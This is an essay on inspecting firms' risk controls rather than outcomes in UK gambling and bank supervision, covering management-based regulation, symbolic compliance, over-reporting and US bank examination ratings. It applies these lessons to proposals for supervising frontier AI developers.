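# Inspecting Risk Controls Rather Than Outcomes: What Gambling and Banking Supervision Can Teach Frontier AI Regulation

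## What it means to inspect controls rather than outcomes

Supervision is the continuing oversight of particular firms by officials who can demand private information and use judgement about when to act. It developed in banking, and British officials now also supervise insurers and gambling companies. Supervisors ultimately care about outcomes, such as a gambler's losses, laundered money or the collapse of a bank. These harms are often rare, slow to appear or hard to observe, so supervisors spend much of their effort on a firm's systems and controls, which they can inspect on any working day. These are the policies, procedures, staff, technology and checks the firm uses to manage a risk.

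### Three ways to regulate

Suppose a government wants fewer people to ruin themselves gambling online. It could prescribe a method, such as capping the stake on each spin of a slot game. It could penalize a result, such as by fining an operator for every customer who goes bankrupt. Or it could require each operator to work out how its own customers come to harm, build controls against that, and open the controls to inspection. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes these approaches by the stage at which the regulator intervenes. Technology-based regulation governs how the firm acts, performance-based regulation governs the results, and management-based regulation, the third approach, starts with how the firm plans.

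Meat inspection is one example. American inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which rarely catches microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture issued rules that required meat and poultry plants to analyse their own hazards. A plant lists what could go wrong at each stage of processing and identifies the points where it can control each hazard. It sets its own limit for each point, decides how often to check it, and writes down what staff will do when a reading breaches the limit. Government inspectors read the plan and the records and may take their own samples, but they need not approve the plan in advance. Although this is a model case of management-based regulation, it also allows penalties for bad results. Inspectors can later find the plant in violation either because the plan is inadequate or because contaminated meat has left the building.

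American regulators took a similar approach to chemical plants after the 1984 accident in Bhopal, India, which killed more than 2,000 people. Rules adopted in 1992 require firms that handle dangerous chemicals to analyse what could go wrong, write procedures to reduce the risk and make sure staff follow them.

Coglianese and Lazer think management-based regulation suits industries where firms differ a good deal and the harm is hard to monitor. If the firms were all alike, the regulator could write one method for everybody, and if the harm were easy to measure, it could set a limit and leave the rest to the firm. Management-based regulation also leaves decisions with the people who know most about the risk. Its drawbacks are that nobody can say exactly what good management is, and that the regulator has to involve itself at several stages of the firm's work instead of one.

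### Design, operation and effect

An inspector can ask whether a control is well conceived (its design), whether staff and systems carry it out (its operation), and whether it reduces the harm it targets (its effect). The answers can differ widely for the same control.

Daniel loses about £40 a week at an online casino for a year, then £300 a week for four weeks, and then £900 a week, mostly after midnight. Under the casino's written policy, software flags any account that loses more than £2,000 in thirty days. An employee must then speak to the customer within a day and suggest a deposit limit. A month later, someone must check the account again to see whether the conversation changed anything.

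An inspector could find a weakness in this design without a site visit. With these numbers, the software flags Daniel only in the sixth week after his losses first jumped. A rule that compared customers with their own past could have flagged him in the first week, and a rule based on the hour of play would have provided a second reason to flag him.

An inspector can't tell from the policy document how the control operates in practice. Daniel's account may be flagged on time but then wait three weeks in a queue. The "contact" may be an automated email that he never opens but the casino logs as a conversation. To find this out, an inspector has to examine accounts like Daniel's and compare the dates.

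Now suppose an employee does telephone on time, and Daniel's losses at the casino fall to nothing the next month. The call may have worked, or he may have run out of money or opened an account with a competitor. The casino may not be able to tell which from its own records. To learn whether such calls reduce harm, someone would have to compare many customers who got one with similar customers who did not, and preferably see what both groups spent elsewhere. So a firm can have a sensible control that its staff follow faithfully and still reduce no harm. Box-ticking is the usual name for meeting the visible requirements of a control or an inspection without reducing the risk.

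The American meat rules contain the same distinction. A plant must have a plan, verify that it keeps to its own limits, and have a way to evaluate whether the plan works. The plant does this evaluation itself, at least at first.

### Who supervises what in Britain

A company that offers gambling to customers in Great Britain needs a licence from the Gambling Commission. Parliament set out the aims of licensing in the Gambling Act 2005: to keep gambling from causing or supporting crime, to ensure that it is fair and open, and to protect children and other vulnerable people from harm or exploitation. None of these aims is a numerical target. The Commission pursues them largely through licence conditions and codes of practice, and it checks the controls that operators build to comply.

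Two regulators share the supervision of banks. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates conduct, and its remit includes banks' anti-money-laundering (AML) controls, which are the customer checks, transaction monitoring and reporting meant to keep criminal money out. The FCA looks at these controls largely because nobody can count the laundered money that a bank failed to notice.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, is responsible for prudential supervision, which means keeping banks and insurers solvent and able to pay what they owe. It oversees around 1,292 firms, according to its *We are the Prudential Regulation Authority*. *The Prudential Regulation Authority's approach to banking supervision* (2023) states that the PRA aims to keep failures from disrupting the financial system and does not seek a "zero-failure regime". A bank's failure alone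 therefore does not prove that supervision failed, which makes the PRA's own performance harder to judge.

The PRA sets a minimum amount of capital for each bank and also assesses the bank's management, risk controls and readiness for trouble. It sorts firms into four categories by the damage they could do to the financial system, and into five stages by how close they are to failing. It does not routinely disclose the second rating, even to the firm. In on-site inspections, its staff assess whether the control framework is adequate to prevent fraud and other operational failures serious enough to threaten the bank. On money laundering, the PRA draws on the FCA's findings. It describes itself as "not a 'fraud' regulator" and does not set out to uncover every instance of malpractice, so a clean inspection establishes less than most depositors would suppose. The Bank of England has also announced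 that the supervisory cycle will move from one year to two in 2026.

### The steps of an inspection

The Gambling Commission's *Compliance assessments* sets out what an operator such as Daniel's casino should expect. The Commission normally sends a letter first, giving the date and the names of the people who must attend, but it sometimes arrives unannounced. Before the visit, officials request the main policies and procedures. They also look at public material such as advertising and promotions, and may ask for a test account to use the website as a customer would. Most of this is evidence about the design of the controls. By this stage the officials would know about the £2,000 trigger and could object to it.

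A full assessment then takes three to five days of the operator's time. Officials interview the people in key positions and ask for evidence of procedures at work, on the principle of "show me, don't tell me". In a walk-through, for example, an employee follows an alert on screen from the flag to the phone call to the closing note while the inspector watches. This gives evidence that the procedure is in use, but it covers only one alert, and staff have had time to prepare if the visit was announced.

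The sample of customer accounts is a harder test. The Gambling Commission may ask for customer records and the audit trail behind them, which would show when Daniel's losses passed the threshold, when anyone contacted him and what he did next. The published outline gives no sample size and no rule for choosing the accounts. Both matter, because a casino that chose its own files would presumably choose ones that reflected well on it.

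Some assessments are less thorough. A targeted assessment lasts one to three days and often checks whether an operator has fixed earlier failings. A thematic assessment examines a specific question, typically at several operators, and usually lasts no more than a day. Bank supervisors use the term "horizontal examination" for inspecting several firms on the same question. Comparing firms is useful because a three-week queue looks much worse when the inspector knows that competitors clear theirs overnight.

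The Commission considers harm mainly when it decides how to respond to its findings, since this sequence has no separate step for assessing effect. It aims to send those findings in a letter within 14 days. If it finds no problems or only minor ones, it takes no further action. If it finds serious failings but is satisfied that consumers are not at risk, it issues an improvement notice, gives the operator at most three months to fix them, and then reassesses. If it finds breaches and either harm or a risk of harm, it considers a formal investigation, which can end in a financial settlement, a licence review or a licence suspension.

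The Commission has also been piloting "special measures", a period of strict supervision for operators that admit their failings, act at once to reduce the risk and offer to give up any profit they made from non-compliance. Operators with a long record of breaches, or whose customers have suffered significant harm, do not qualify. Operators that still fail to comply under special measures face an investigation.

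Bank supervision uses the same elements in a less fixed order. The PRA collects data from banks continuously, meets their directors, and sends specialists to examine a single area, such as a trading desk, through interviews, internal documents and testing. Senior officials then meet to agree on the main risks at each bank. The PRA sends a letter listing the actions it requires and tells the board how and when it will verify them. It says it considers banks' arguments, but it warns them not to treat the relationship as a negotiation.

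### Outside reviewers and named managers

Some questions need more time or expertise than a supervisor has. Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the FCA and the PRA have an outside expert, known as a skilled person, review a firm. The expert is usually a professional services company. According to the FCA's *Skilled person reports 2025/26*, the FCA used the power in 31 cases that year. Financial crime was the most common subject, with 12 reviews, followed by controls and risk management with eight. The FCA sets the scope of each review, and the firm pays for it. The 19 reviews that finished during the year cost an average of £2.5 million each.

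The PRA orders reviews of this kind to diagnose or prevent a problem, to track a known risk or to help repair damage. Being reviewed does not imply wrongdoing. The PRA now uses these reviews more routinely than it once did.

The firm under review usually appoints the reviewer, though the FCA has to approve the choice. Firms made the appointment in 26 of the FCA's 31 cases, and the FCA's *Skilled person reviews* shows that they also did so for all eight reviews commissioned between April and June 2026. A reviewer who hopes for more work from banks has some reason to be lenient with them. The FCA's control over the scope reduces that problem but doesn't remove it.

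Supervisors also want a named person to answer for each control. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a bank must allocate responsibilities to individual senior managers and write them down, and both regulators must approve each manager before they take up the post. Managers must take reasonable steps to prevent or stop breaches in their area, and they remain accountable for work they delegate. When the PRA's letter arrives, the bank assigns a senior manager to each key risk and action, and the PRA may ask how success or failure will affect that person's pay. The PRA can also fine senior managers, censure them publicly or ban them from such posts. The Gambling Commission can similarly suspend personal licences.

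This gives someone inside the firm a personal reason to find out whether a control works before an inspector asks. It may also give them a reason to collect paperwork proving they took reasonable steps, which is not quite the same as finding out whether the control works.

The regime may soon shrink. In October 2026 the FCA and PRA proposed ending formal certification for about 139,000 staff below senior manager level. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports the FCA's estimate that this would save firms £229.9 million a year. For some senior posts, firms would notify the regulator of an appointment instead of seeking approval. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports lawyers' concern that this could let unsuitable people through. The PRA's consultation closes on 22 January 2027.

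### Why the question has reached frontier AI

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, write safety frameworks that state which dangerous capabilities they test for, what safeguards they then apply and who decides. These frameworks are controls, like the casino's policy, and somebody has to check whether they are sound, whether staff follow them and whether they reduce the risk. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, argues that the technology changes too fast for rigid rules and that many of the most serious risks are still speculative, so a regulator has few bad outcomes to punish. He would bar companies from training models above a set amount of computing power unless they submit to supervisors who can read internal documents, observe meetings and delay a release. Bennett, in *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI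 companies*, observes that supervisors generally assess a company's process for managing risk before they assess the risk itself, and would have AI supervisors do the same. Leicht, in *Send them in*, describes outsiders' current access to the developers as purely voluntary. Other proposals would have the state license private bodies that compete to certify developers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* opposes this idea because developers would choose who assesses them, a problem that also arises when a bank chooses its own skilled person.

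## What theory says an inspection can reveal

### When to rely on a firm's own plans

Coglianese and Lazer recommend management-based regulation where firms differ and harm is hard to measure, and they base this advice on how hard it is for a government to get information. A rule that prescribes one method works poorly when methods differ from firm to firm, and just as poorly when they change every year, so even an industry with only a handful of firms can be too varied for such a rule. If the regulator also has no easy way to measure the harm, or something that closely tracks it, the firm knows much more than the regulator, and requiring the firm to use its knowledge may be the best option left.

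This argument is about why the alternatives fail, and it doesn't establish that inspecting management will work. Coglianese and Lazer concede that the same conditions make good management harder to recognise. An inspector who can't measure contamination and has never seen two plants work the same way has little to compare a plan with.

An older proposal, enforced self-regulation, gives the inspector a firmer standard. The criminologist John Braithwaite put it forward in 1982 and developed it with the legal scholar Ian Ayres in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Each firm writes its own rules, and the regulator approves them or sends them back. A compliance group inside the firm checks that the firm follows them and must tell the regulator if management overrules it. The state can punish the firm for breaking its own rules. Ayres and Braithwaite expected such rules to cost less and work better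 than the government's, and to seem more reasonable to managers. Such rules also make breaches easier to spot. Daniel's casino promised to speak to him within a day, so a three-week queue breaks its own rule.

Firms that write their own rules may choose ones they can easily keep. Approving the rules in advance is supposed to prevent this, but it takes money and expertise. Canada required fish processors to get their food safety plans approved before using them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had fewer resources, reviewed plans only during inspections.

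Enforcement also affects how hard a firm looks for its own risks. Coglianese and Lazer illustrate this with a firm deciding whether to pay for a study of its operations. The study has a 10% chance of finding a change that saves $1 million, and otherwise finds nothing. Its expected benefit is $100,000, so the firm will pay for any study that costs less. If the study also has a 10% chance of uncovering a hazard that the regulator will force the firm to fix for $2 million, the expected benefit becomes an expected loss of $100,000, and the firm is better off not looking. A regulator that enforces only the plans firms choose to make may therefore get fewer plans, or plans that omit hazards that are expensive to fix.

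Requiring a firm to write a plan is sometimes enough to change what it does. Massachusetts required firms to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but didn't require them to carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities carried out at least some of the projects they had identified, many of which presumably saved money. Coglianese and Lazer think firms more often need pressure both to plan properly and to follow through. The regulator then has to judge the plan as well as the firm's conduct, and the hazards that only an insider would notice are the easiest to leave out of the plan.

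The early years of the American food rules show how much an inspection can miss. FDA inspectors visited fish processors once a year and examined a single product line. In about half of the visits that line was not running, so they could only read the paperwork. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant it oversaw, but they could judge only whether staff followed the plant's safety plan, because they lacked the expertise to judge the plan itself. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, and in 42 of those the plant's hazard analysis was incomplete. The 47 were under 1% of all plants and may not have been typical. Still, the result suggests that inspectors can check a plant's operation every day for years and miss basic faults in the design of its plan.

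### Rules that measure something other than risk

A further difficulty in banking is that nobody can observe a bank's risk of failure. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, Daniel Tarullo, a former governor of the US Federal Reserve, contrasts this risk with pollution, which the Environmental Protection Agency can measure as it leaves a chimney. He says no agency could enforce a rule that a bank must run no more than a 1% risk of failure, so regulators must use surrogates. The main one is capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. Regulators give each type of asset a risk weight, based largely on how such assets performed in the past, and a bank must hold more capital against assets with higher weights.

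A bank can satisfy a rule of this kind while its risk grows. Under the original international capital rules, a line of credit (a promise to lend on request) had a risk weight of zero if it lasted up to a year and 50% if it lasted longer. A high percentage of credit lines soon ran for just under a year. Regulators had presumably based the zero weight on a mixture of lines, many of them much shorter, so the typical line was now riskier than they had assumed, although no bank had broken a rule. After the 2007–2009 financial crisis, regulators imposed charges on all committed lines. Tarullo has since heard that some banks offer lines that are uncommitted on paper but informally promise to honour them. Banks do not formally report these lines, so it takes someone inside the bank to spot them.

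A bank can also take on more risk than the rule accounts for without trying to evade it. The rule sets a mortgage's risk weight on the assumption that the bank competently checked whether the borrower could pay. If the bank didn't, the loan gets the same weight but is more likely to default. Badly made loans may perform well for years, until house prices fall or a recession arrives. Because a bank's raw material is money, it can move into a new kind of lending much faster than a factory can change its products.

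Tarullo concludes that supervisors should enforce the rules and also find practices that leave a bank compliant but riskier than the rules were meant to allow. He does not want them to use this second task to raise the requirements by stealth.

I think his argument also applies to the supervisors' own evidence.

A written policy, a trained compliance officer and a risk committee that meets every month are also surrogates. If a bank knows that examiners check for a committee, it can hold the monthly meetings without deciding anything in them. An inspection adds most when examiners look for things the firm did not expect to show them.

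### Seeing a problem and proving it

*Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2022) bases its theory of supervision on the difference between observable and verifiable information. Information is observable if the supervisor can see it, and verifiable if an outsider such as a judge could confirm it. For example, an examiner who interviews a bank's staff for a week may learn something important, such as that the head of risk is afraid of the head of trading, without being able to prove it in court. A binding rule needs verifiable information, whereas a supervisor can act on information that is only observable. Liberty Street Economics (2016), the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, uses the terms "hard" and "soft" information in its plain-language account of the theory.

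The bank may not fix the problem unprompted, because its interests differ from society's. Its owners have limited liability, deposit insurance keeps its funding cheap, and its failure would hurt people outside the bank.

Supervisors can therefore learn more than rules can capture, but they have a harder time acting on what they learn. The bank can dispute the examiner's impression, and she then has to persuade it or find a document that supports her view. Her judgement is also hard for outsiders to check, because a shrewd assessment can look the same to them as a lazy or friendly one.

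Some controls produce both kinds of evidence. The dates on Daniel's account are verifiable, and an inspector listening to the phone call could judge whether the employee was trying to help him or rushing through a script. If the casino records its calls, a second inspector can listen too, which brings that judgment closer to proof.

### How much a pass is worth

A hypothetical example shows how much a regulator can learn from inspections. Of 1,000 firms, 200 (20%) have unsound controls, meaning controls that are badly designed or that staff don't carry out. Inspections catch 60% of the unsound firms and wrongly fail 10% of the sound ones.

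The inspection fails 120 unsound firms and passes the other 80. It fails 80 sound firms and passes 720. Of the 800 firms that pass, 80 are unsound. The chance that a given firm has unsound controls is therefore 20% before the inspection and 10% if it passes.

Now suppose the firms learn the checklist. The unsound ones write the missing policy and rehearse the interviews without changing how they work, and the inspection catches only 20% of them. Then 160 unsound firms pass along with 720 sound ones, so a firm that passes still has about an 18% chance of having unsound controls, compared with 20% before the inspection.

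| Share of unsound firms caught | Unsound firms that pass | Sound firms that pass | Chance that a passing firm is unsound | Chance that a failing firm is unsound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80 | 720 | 10% | 60% |
| 20% | 160 | 720 | 18% | 33% |
| 10% | 180 | 720 | 20% | 20% |

As detection falls, both a fail and a pass become less informative. If inspections detect only 20% of unsound firms, two-thirds of the firms that fail are sound, so the regulator spends most of its follow-up work on the wrong firms. At 10% detection, sound and unsound firms fail at the same rate, so the result doesn't help the regulator tell them apart. Failures fall from 200 to 120 when firms learn the checklist, and a regulator could easily mistake this drop for an improvement in the industry.

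A second inspection helps if it can catch what the first one missed. If its errors are independent of the first's, and it also catches 60% of unsound firms, the chance that a firm with two passes is unsound falls to about 5%. If it uses the same checklist, the 80 unsound firms that passed the first time will probably pass again. This is a reason to vary the method between visits, for example by using interviews on the first visit and checking a random sample of files on the second.

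These figures concern design and operation only. The 720 sound firms may be faithfully running controls that do not reduce harm.

### How little a clean record is worth

When accidents are rare, judging firms by their accidents rather than by inspection takes a very long time. Suppose a developer has released 30 AI systems without an accident, and each release carries the same unknown risk, *p*. The chance of 30 clean releases is (1 − *p*)³⁰. Statisticians conventionally rule out a value of *p* only if it would have made the clean record less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)³⁰ to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 9.5%. So at 95% confidence, the clean record is still compatible with a risk of nearly one accident in ten releases.

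The developer would need about 300 clean releases to rule out a risk above 1%, and about 3,000 to rule out a risk above 0.1%. These figures assume that the releases are alike. If each system can do more than the last, earlier releases are weak evidence about the next one.

Suppose that, among the same 1,000 invented firms, a sound firm has a 1% chance of an accident each year and an unsound firm has a 5% chance. After one year without an accident, the chance that a firm is unsound falls from 20% to 19.3%. It takes about 20 accident-free years to lower it to 10%, which the good inspection did in one visit. Even the inspection whose checklist everyone has learned lowers it by as much as nearly three accident-free years do.

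Accidents are also informative. In this example, a firm that has an accident has a 56% probability of being unsound, almost as high as a firm that fails the good inspection. But the regulator gets this information only after the harm has occurred, and some harms are too severe to allow even once.

### Could firms simply look compliant?

All of this depends on inspections continuing to catch unsound firms, and several scholars doubt that they will. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), written after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Krawiec studied American laws that reduce a company's liability if it can show an "effective" internal compliance programme. She argues that the signs of such a programme are easy to mimic, and that courts and regulators struggle to tell whether it works, especially after the event. A company that profits from breaking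 the law can buy a code of conduct and a training course and carry on as before. Managers may also gain from misconduct while shareholders bear most of the losses.

Krawiec expects penalties to deter less misconduct, because offenders can use their programmes as a defence. Honest companies would also spend more than they need to, because a programme below the industry standard exposes them to harsh treatment when an employee eventually breaks the law.

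Krawiec's argument is strongest for evidence that a bad firm can produce as easily as a good one. Any casino can buy a well-written policy, but it is harder to fake two hundred account histories in which the software's alerts, the phone records and the customers' later deposits agree, particularly if the inspector picks the accounts. Supervisors also have advantages over the courts she had in mind, since they can visit before anything goes wrong and come back. She does not claim that cooperative regulation always fails, and she accepts that most managers are probably sincere about preventing violations.

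The outcome data are mildly encouraging. Coglianese and Lazer report that Salmonella in the meat the Department of Agriculture sampled fell by between 10% and 60%, depending on the product, after the hazard rules took effect. But the department also set limits for Salmonella, so the fall can't be credited to the plans alone. Massachusetts recorded an 87% reduction in toxic emissions between 1990 and 1999, but many New England states without a comparable law also did better than the national average. Coglianese and Lazer warn that figures like these do not control for other causes. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, conclude that such strategies can produce good results, though probably not reliably enough to be the mainstay of environmental protection.

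The sociologist Lauren Edelman's theory of symbolic compliance does not assume that firms act in bad faith. American civil rights law banned workplace discrimination without specifying what employers had to do. Employers responded with written policies, equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which personnel professionals promoted and other employers copied. Over time, judges came to treat these structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked, so employers had in effect set the standard by which they were judged.

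This is a problem for horizontal examinations. Comparing firms can reveal one that lags behind its competitors, but not a weakness they all share, such as treating an automated email as good practice. To find that weakness, a supervisor needs evidence from outside the industry, such as a trial of whether the emails change what gamblers do. Edelman does allow that symbolic structures can become substantive. Some of the people who work in an equal opportunity office, for example, will take its purpose seriously.

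In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting professor Michael Power made a broader complaint about auditing, which had spread through British public life. He observed that auditors increasingly checked an organisation's internal controls rather than its work, and that organisations rearranged their work to leave a trail auditors could follow. He thought these audits often reassured outsiders without giving them much knowledge, and noted that nobody could say clearly what a successful audit had achieved.

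Power describes two ways for audit to go wrong. An organisation may keep audit apart from its other work by having a separate office produce the paperwork, or it may let audit take over until staff serve the records instead of the public. These cover so many cases that the theory is hard to refute, but one part of it can be tested. If inspections produce only comfort, which is the bottom row of the table, firms that pass should later get into trouble as often as firms that fail. If passing firms do better, the inspections have detected a real difference between firms, even if they look ritualised.

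### When fear of fines drowns the signal

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) describes firms that do too much, whereas sceptics usually worry that firms will do too little while appearing to comply. The paper is about suspicious activity reports, which banks file with the authorities when they suspect money laundering. The authorities fine a bank for failing to report a transfer that turns out to be laundering, but not for reporting an innocent one.

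In the model, a bank sees an imperfect signal about each transfer. It can't convey everything it knows in a short report, and nobody can later reconstruct what it knew at the time. In Eisenbach and colleagues' terms, the bank's suspicion is not verifiable.

In a hypothetical example, a bank handles 10,000 transfers, of which 100 are laundering. Its software classifies 90% of both laundering and innocent transfers correctly, so it flags 90 of the 100 and also 990 innocent transfers. If the bank reports only what the software flags, the police receive 1,080 reports, of which one in 12 is laundering. Among the transfers the software does not flag, one in 892 is laundering.

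Let each report cost the bank £50, and let the authorities discover one in ten of the laundering transfers it fails to report. Keeping quiet about a flagged transfer then carries a one in 120 chance of a fine, so the bank will report it if the fine is above £6,000. For an unflagged transfer the chance is one in 8,920, and reporting pays only if the fine is above £446,000. Between those two figures the bank reports selectively. Above them it reports all 10,000 transfers, and the police know no more about which to investigate than if it had reported none. (Takáts's full model is richer, because the government chooses how hard to investigate after seeing whether the bank has reported.)

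Takáts recommends lower fines, and possibly a fee for each report. In this example, with a fine of £1 million, a fee of about £63 would stop the bank from reporting unflagged transfers but not flagged ones. He also concludes, counterintuitively, that fines should be smaller when laundering does more harm. The government investigates harder in that case and is more likely to catch a missed report, so the same fine gives the bank a stronger incentive to report.

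A control may produce many reports and still be useless. A bank that files ten times as many reports as another bank looks diligent, but the count alone can't show whether it is being thorough or defensive. An inspector has to examine a sample of the reports, along with some of the transfers the bank chose not to report, and judge whether the bank could tell suspicious transfers from ordinary ones.

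Takáts's model assumes that banks are honest informants, but a bank that knowingly profits from criminals may still need the threat of a large fine. Reports in the model are also only a yes or no, while a real report can explain the grounds for suspicion, which lets investigators rank it. Pressure from supervisors can also produce useful reports. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) found that inspections of Italian banks led to more reports, and not just more low-quality ones. Still, Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues call useless over-reporting a crucial shortcoming that any anti-money-laundering system has to address.

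## What bank examination data show

Banking offers the best test of whether firms that pass an inspection later do better than firms that fail it. American examiners have graded banks on a common scale for decades, the government records every failure, and researchers at the Federal Reserve can match the grades to the failures.

### How the ratings work

Examiners normally inspect a US bank on site every 12 or 18 months. They score it from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk (CAMELS). They also give it a confidential composite rating on the same scale, using judgement rather than a formula to combine the six scores.

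The official rating definitions combine a bank's finances with the quality of its management. A bank rated 2 is fundamentally sound, has satisfactory risk management, and has a board able and willing to correct its weaknesses. At a bank rated 3, managers may lack the ability or the will to fix problems, though failure still looks unlikely. A 4 means failure is a distinct possibility, and a 5 means it is highly probable.

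*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses confidential records of more than 200,000 examinations of US commercial banks from 2000 to 2023. The records cover around 10,000 banks, about 550 of which failed.

| Composite rating | All banks | Failing banks, last five years | Failing banks, last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (strong) | 32% | 6% | 1% |
| 2 (satisfactory) | 57% | 46% | 6% |
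| 3 (less than satisfactory) | 7% | 12% | 6% |
| 4 (deficient) | 2% | 13% | 17% |
| 5 (critically deficient) | 1% | 24% | 70% |

### How well ratings predict failure

In the year before failure, 87% of failing banks were rated 4 or 5. Only 7% were still rated 1 or 2, so Silicon Valley Bank, which had a 2 before it collapsed in 2023, was unusual. Banks rated 1 or 2 almost never failed within the following three years, while 6% of banks rated 4 and 30% of banks rated 5 failed. On this evidence, examinations distinguish sound banks from unsound ones.

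Failure is so rare that even a good rating system raises many false alarms. On average, 0.29% of banks fail within the next year, or 29 in every 10,000. A model that uses the rating can identify about 22 of those 29 while also flagging up to 100 banks that survive. With a looser cut-off, it identifies 26 and flags about 500 survivors. Some of those survivors may have recovered because supervisors stepped in, and flagging them would then have been a success rather than an error.

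The ratings are much worse at predicting bank failures further ahead. Correia and colleagues compared them with a model that uses only a bank's public accounts, including its income, reliance on expensive funding and loan growth. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a bank that later fails as riskier than one that does not, so random guessing scores 0.50. They tested each model on years after those used to build it.

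| When the bank fails | Rating | Public accounts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one year | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| In two to three years | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| In four to five years | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

A bank's loan growth alone (0.74) predicts failure four to five years ahead better than the examiners' rating does. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) called the ratings "reactive, rather than proactive" when they presented *Supervising Failing Banks* at a conference.

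Banks that expand their lending very fast are the most likely to fail within five years, yet their ratings are only slightly worse than those of other banks. Between 2000 and 2007, when credit was growing unusually quickly, the share of banks rated 3 or worse stayed historically low. Examiners may have overlooked the danger, as investors did, or they may have seen it and hesitated, since restraining a growing, profitable bank is harmful and unpopular if the bank turns out to be sound.

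Tomy (2026), an academic at the University of Chicago's business school, thinks predicting failure a year ahead is an undemanding test. The Altman Z-score, a formula that combines a few accounting ratios, predicts corporate bankruptcy a year ahead with 95% accuracy. In *Failing Banks*, which covers 1863 to 2024, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) found that bank failures are also highly predictable from simple figures in public accounts.

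Tomy also suspects that examiners may give a bank a 5 only once its failure is obvious, partly to protect their own reputations. A 5 may also predict failure partly because supervisors, who give the rating, usually decide when a bank closes. Of 557 failures since 2000, all but 28 fell on a Friday, the day the deposit insurer prefers to close banks.

One result suggests that examiners still know things the public accounts do not show. Suppose each model ranks banks by risk of failure, and the list is cut off once it includes a tenth of the banks that will fail within a year. Of the banks on the list, 28% fail if the model uses only the ratings, 30% if it uses only public accounts, and 50% if it uses both. The ratings would not add this much if they merely repeated the accounts. For failures four to five years away, the figure is about 2% for all three models, so the extra knowledge is about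 banks that are already close to failure.

### From suspicion to proof

Comparing ratings with public accounts slightly understates examiners' contribution, because examiners also influence the accounts. A bank has considerable discretion over how much to set aside for bad loans and when to write them off. Correia and colleagues found that the chance of a bank revising its published figures jumps in the month of an examination and the month after, then returns to normal within about six months.

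The corrections are large at weak banks. In the quarter after an examination, a bank within a year of failure had a 30% chance of revising its equity downwards, compared with 3% for banks that survived. A failing bank's equity typically fell by about nine percentage points of assets over the bank's last five years, and about four of those points appeared only after revisions.

Banks know the examination date in advance and might save up their corrections for it. To check this, Correia and colleagues compared examinations led by federal officials with those led by state officials, at banks where the two alternate on a fixed timetable. Corrections were more common after the federal examinations, so the examiners must cause at least some of them. The stricter federal examiners may only make banks report losses sooner than they otherwise would have had to, but a year's delay can be expensive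 for a failing bank.

Banks' original accounts predicted failure within a year almost as well as the corrected ones (0.929 against 0.933). But the banks filed the originals knowing that an examiner would come, so the comparison does not show how honest they would be without examinations.

The clearest sign that banks game their reported figures is at a legal threshold. When a bank's tangible equity falls below 2% of its assets, it counts as critically undercapitalised and the authorities start preparing to close it. Some weak banks that later corrected their accounts had first reported equity just above 2%, but their corrected figures were below it. A rule based only on the figures first reported would have missed these banks.

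Eisenbach and colleagues distinguish between observable and verifiable information. An examiner may suspect that a bank is insolvent, but the strongest legal powers depend on the bank's own reported capital. By making the bank restate its loans, she turns her suspicion into a number that a court would accept. The revised version of *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) emphasizes more strongly that supervisors close banks based on hard information about equity, and that supervision partly produces that information.

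Federal agencies also took public enforcement action against more than 80% of the banks that failed and about 35% of the others. These percentages can't show whether the actions worked, because an order against a bank that survived may have saved it or may have been unnecessary.

The most drastic measure, prompt corrective action, can force a bank to raise new capital. Only about one in four failing banks faced it. The law ties it to very low capital, and few banks report capital that low a year before failure. Even in the last quarter before failure, only 58% were critically undercapitalised. Supervisors often knew that a bank was in serious trouble well before they could use this power.

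### What examiners add to public information

Bank examiners' ratings draw on both data and judgement. Calomiris and Carlson (2018), in *Bank Examiners' Information and Expertise*, divided what examiners knew before the Panic of 1893 into figures that later became public, figures that stayed private, and the examiner's subjective judgement. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, tried to measure how much private information and judgement add to modern ratings.

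The data cover 25,245 examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, between 2005 and 2023. The Federal Reserve alone supervises these companies, so differences between agencies can't distort the results. It gives each company a composite rating from 1 to 5 that covers risk management, financial condition and the effect of its non-bank businesses.

Beyhaghi and colleagues predicted each rating from information available before the examination, then rounded the prediction to a whole number and compared it with the grade the examiner gave. The predictions explained 70% to 80% of the variation in ratings. The strongest predictor was the company's previous rating, which is confidential and reflects what earlier examiners found, so an outsider with the public accounts might not do as well.

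The average gap between predicted and actual rating was 0.219 of a grade, which means that roughly one examination in five departed from the prediction. Gaps were bigger when examiners were better placed to learn something private:

| Circumstance | Difference in the average gap |
|---|---|
| On-site rather than off-site examination | 0.027 of a grade larger |
| Examiner's office within 25 miles rather than over 50 | 0.033 larger |
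| Privately held rather than publicly traded company | 0.042 larger |

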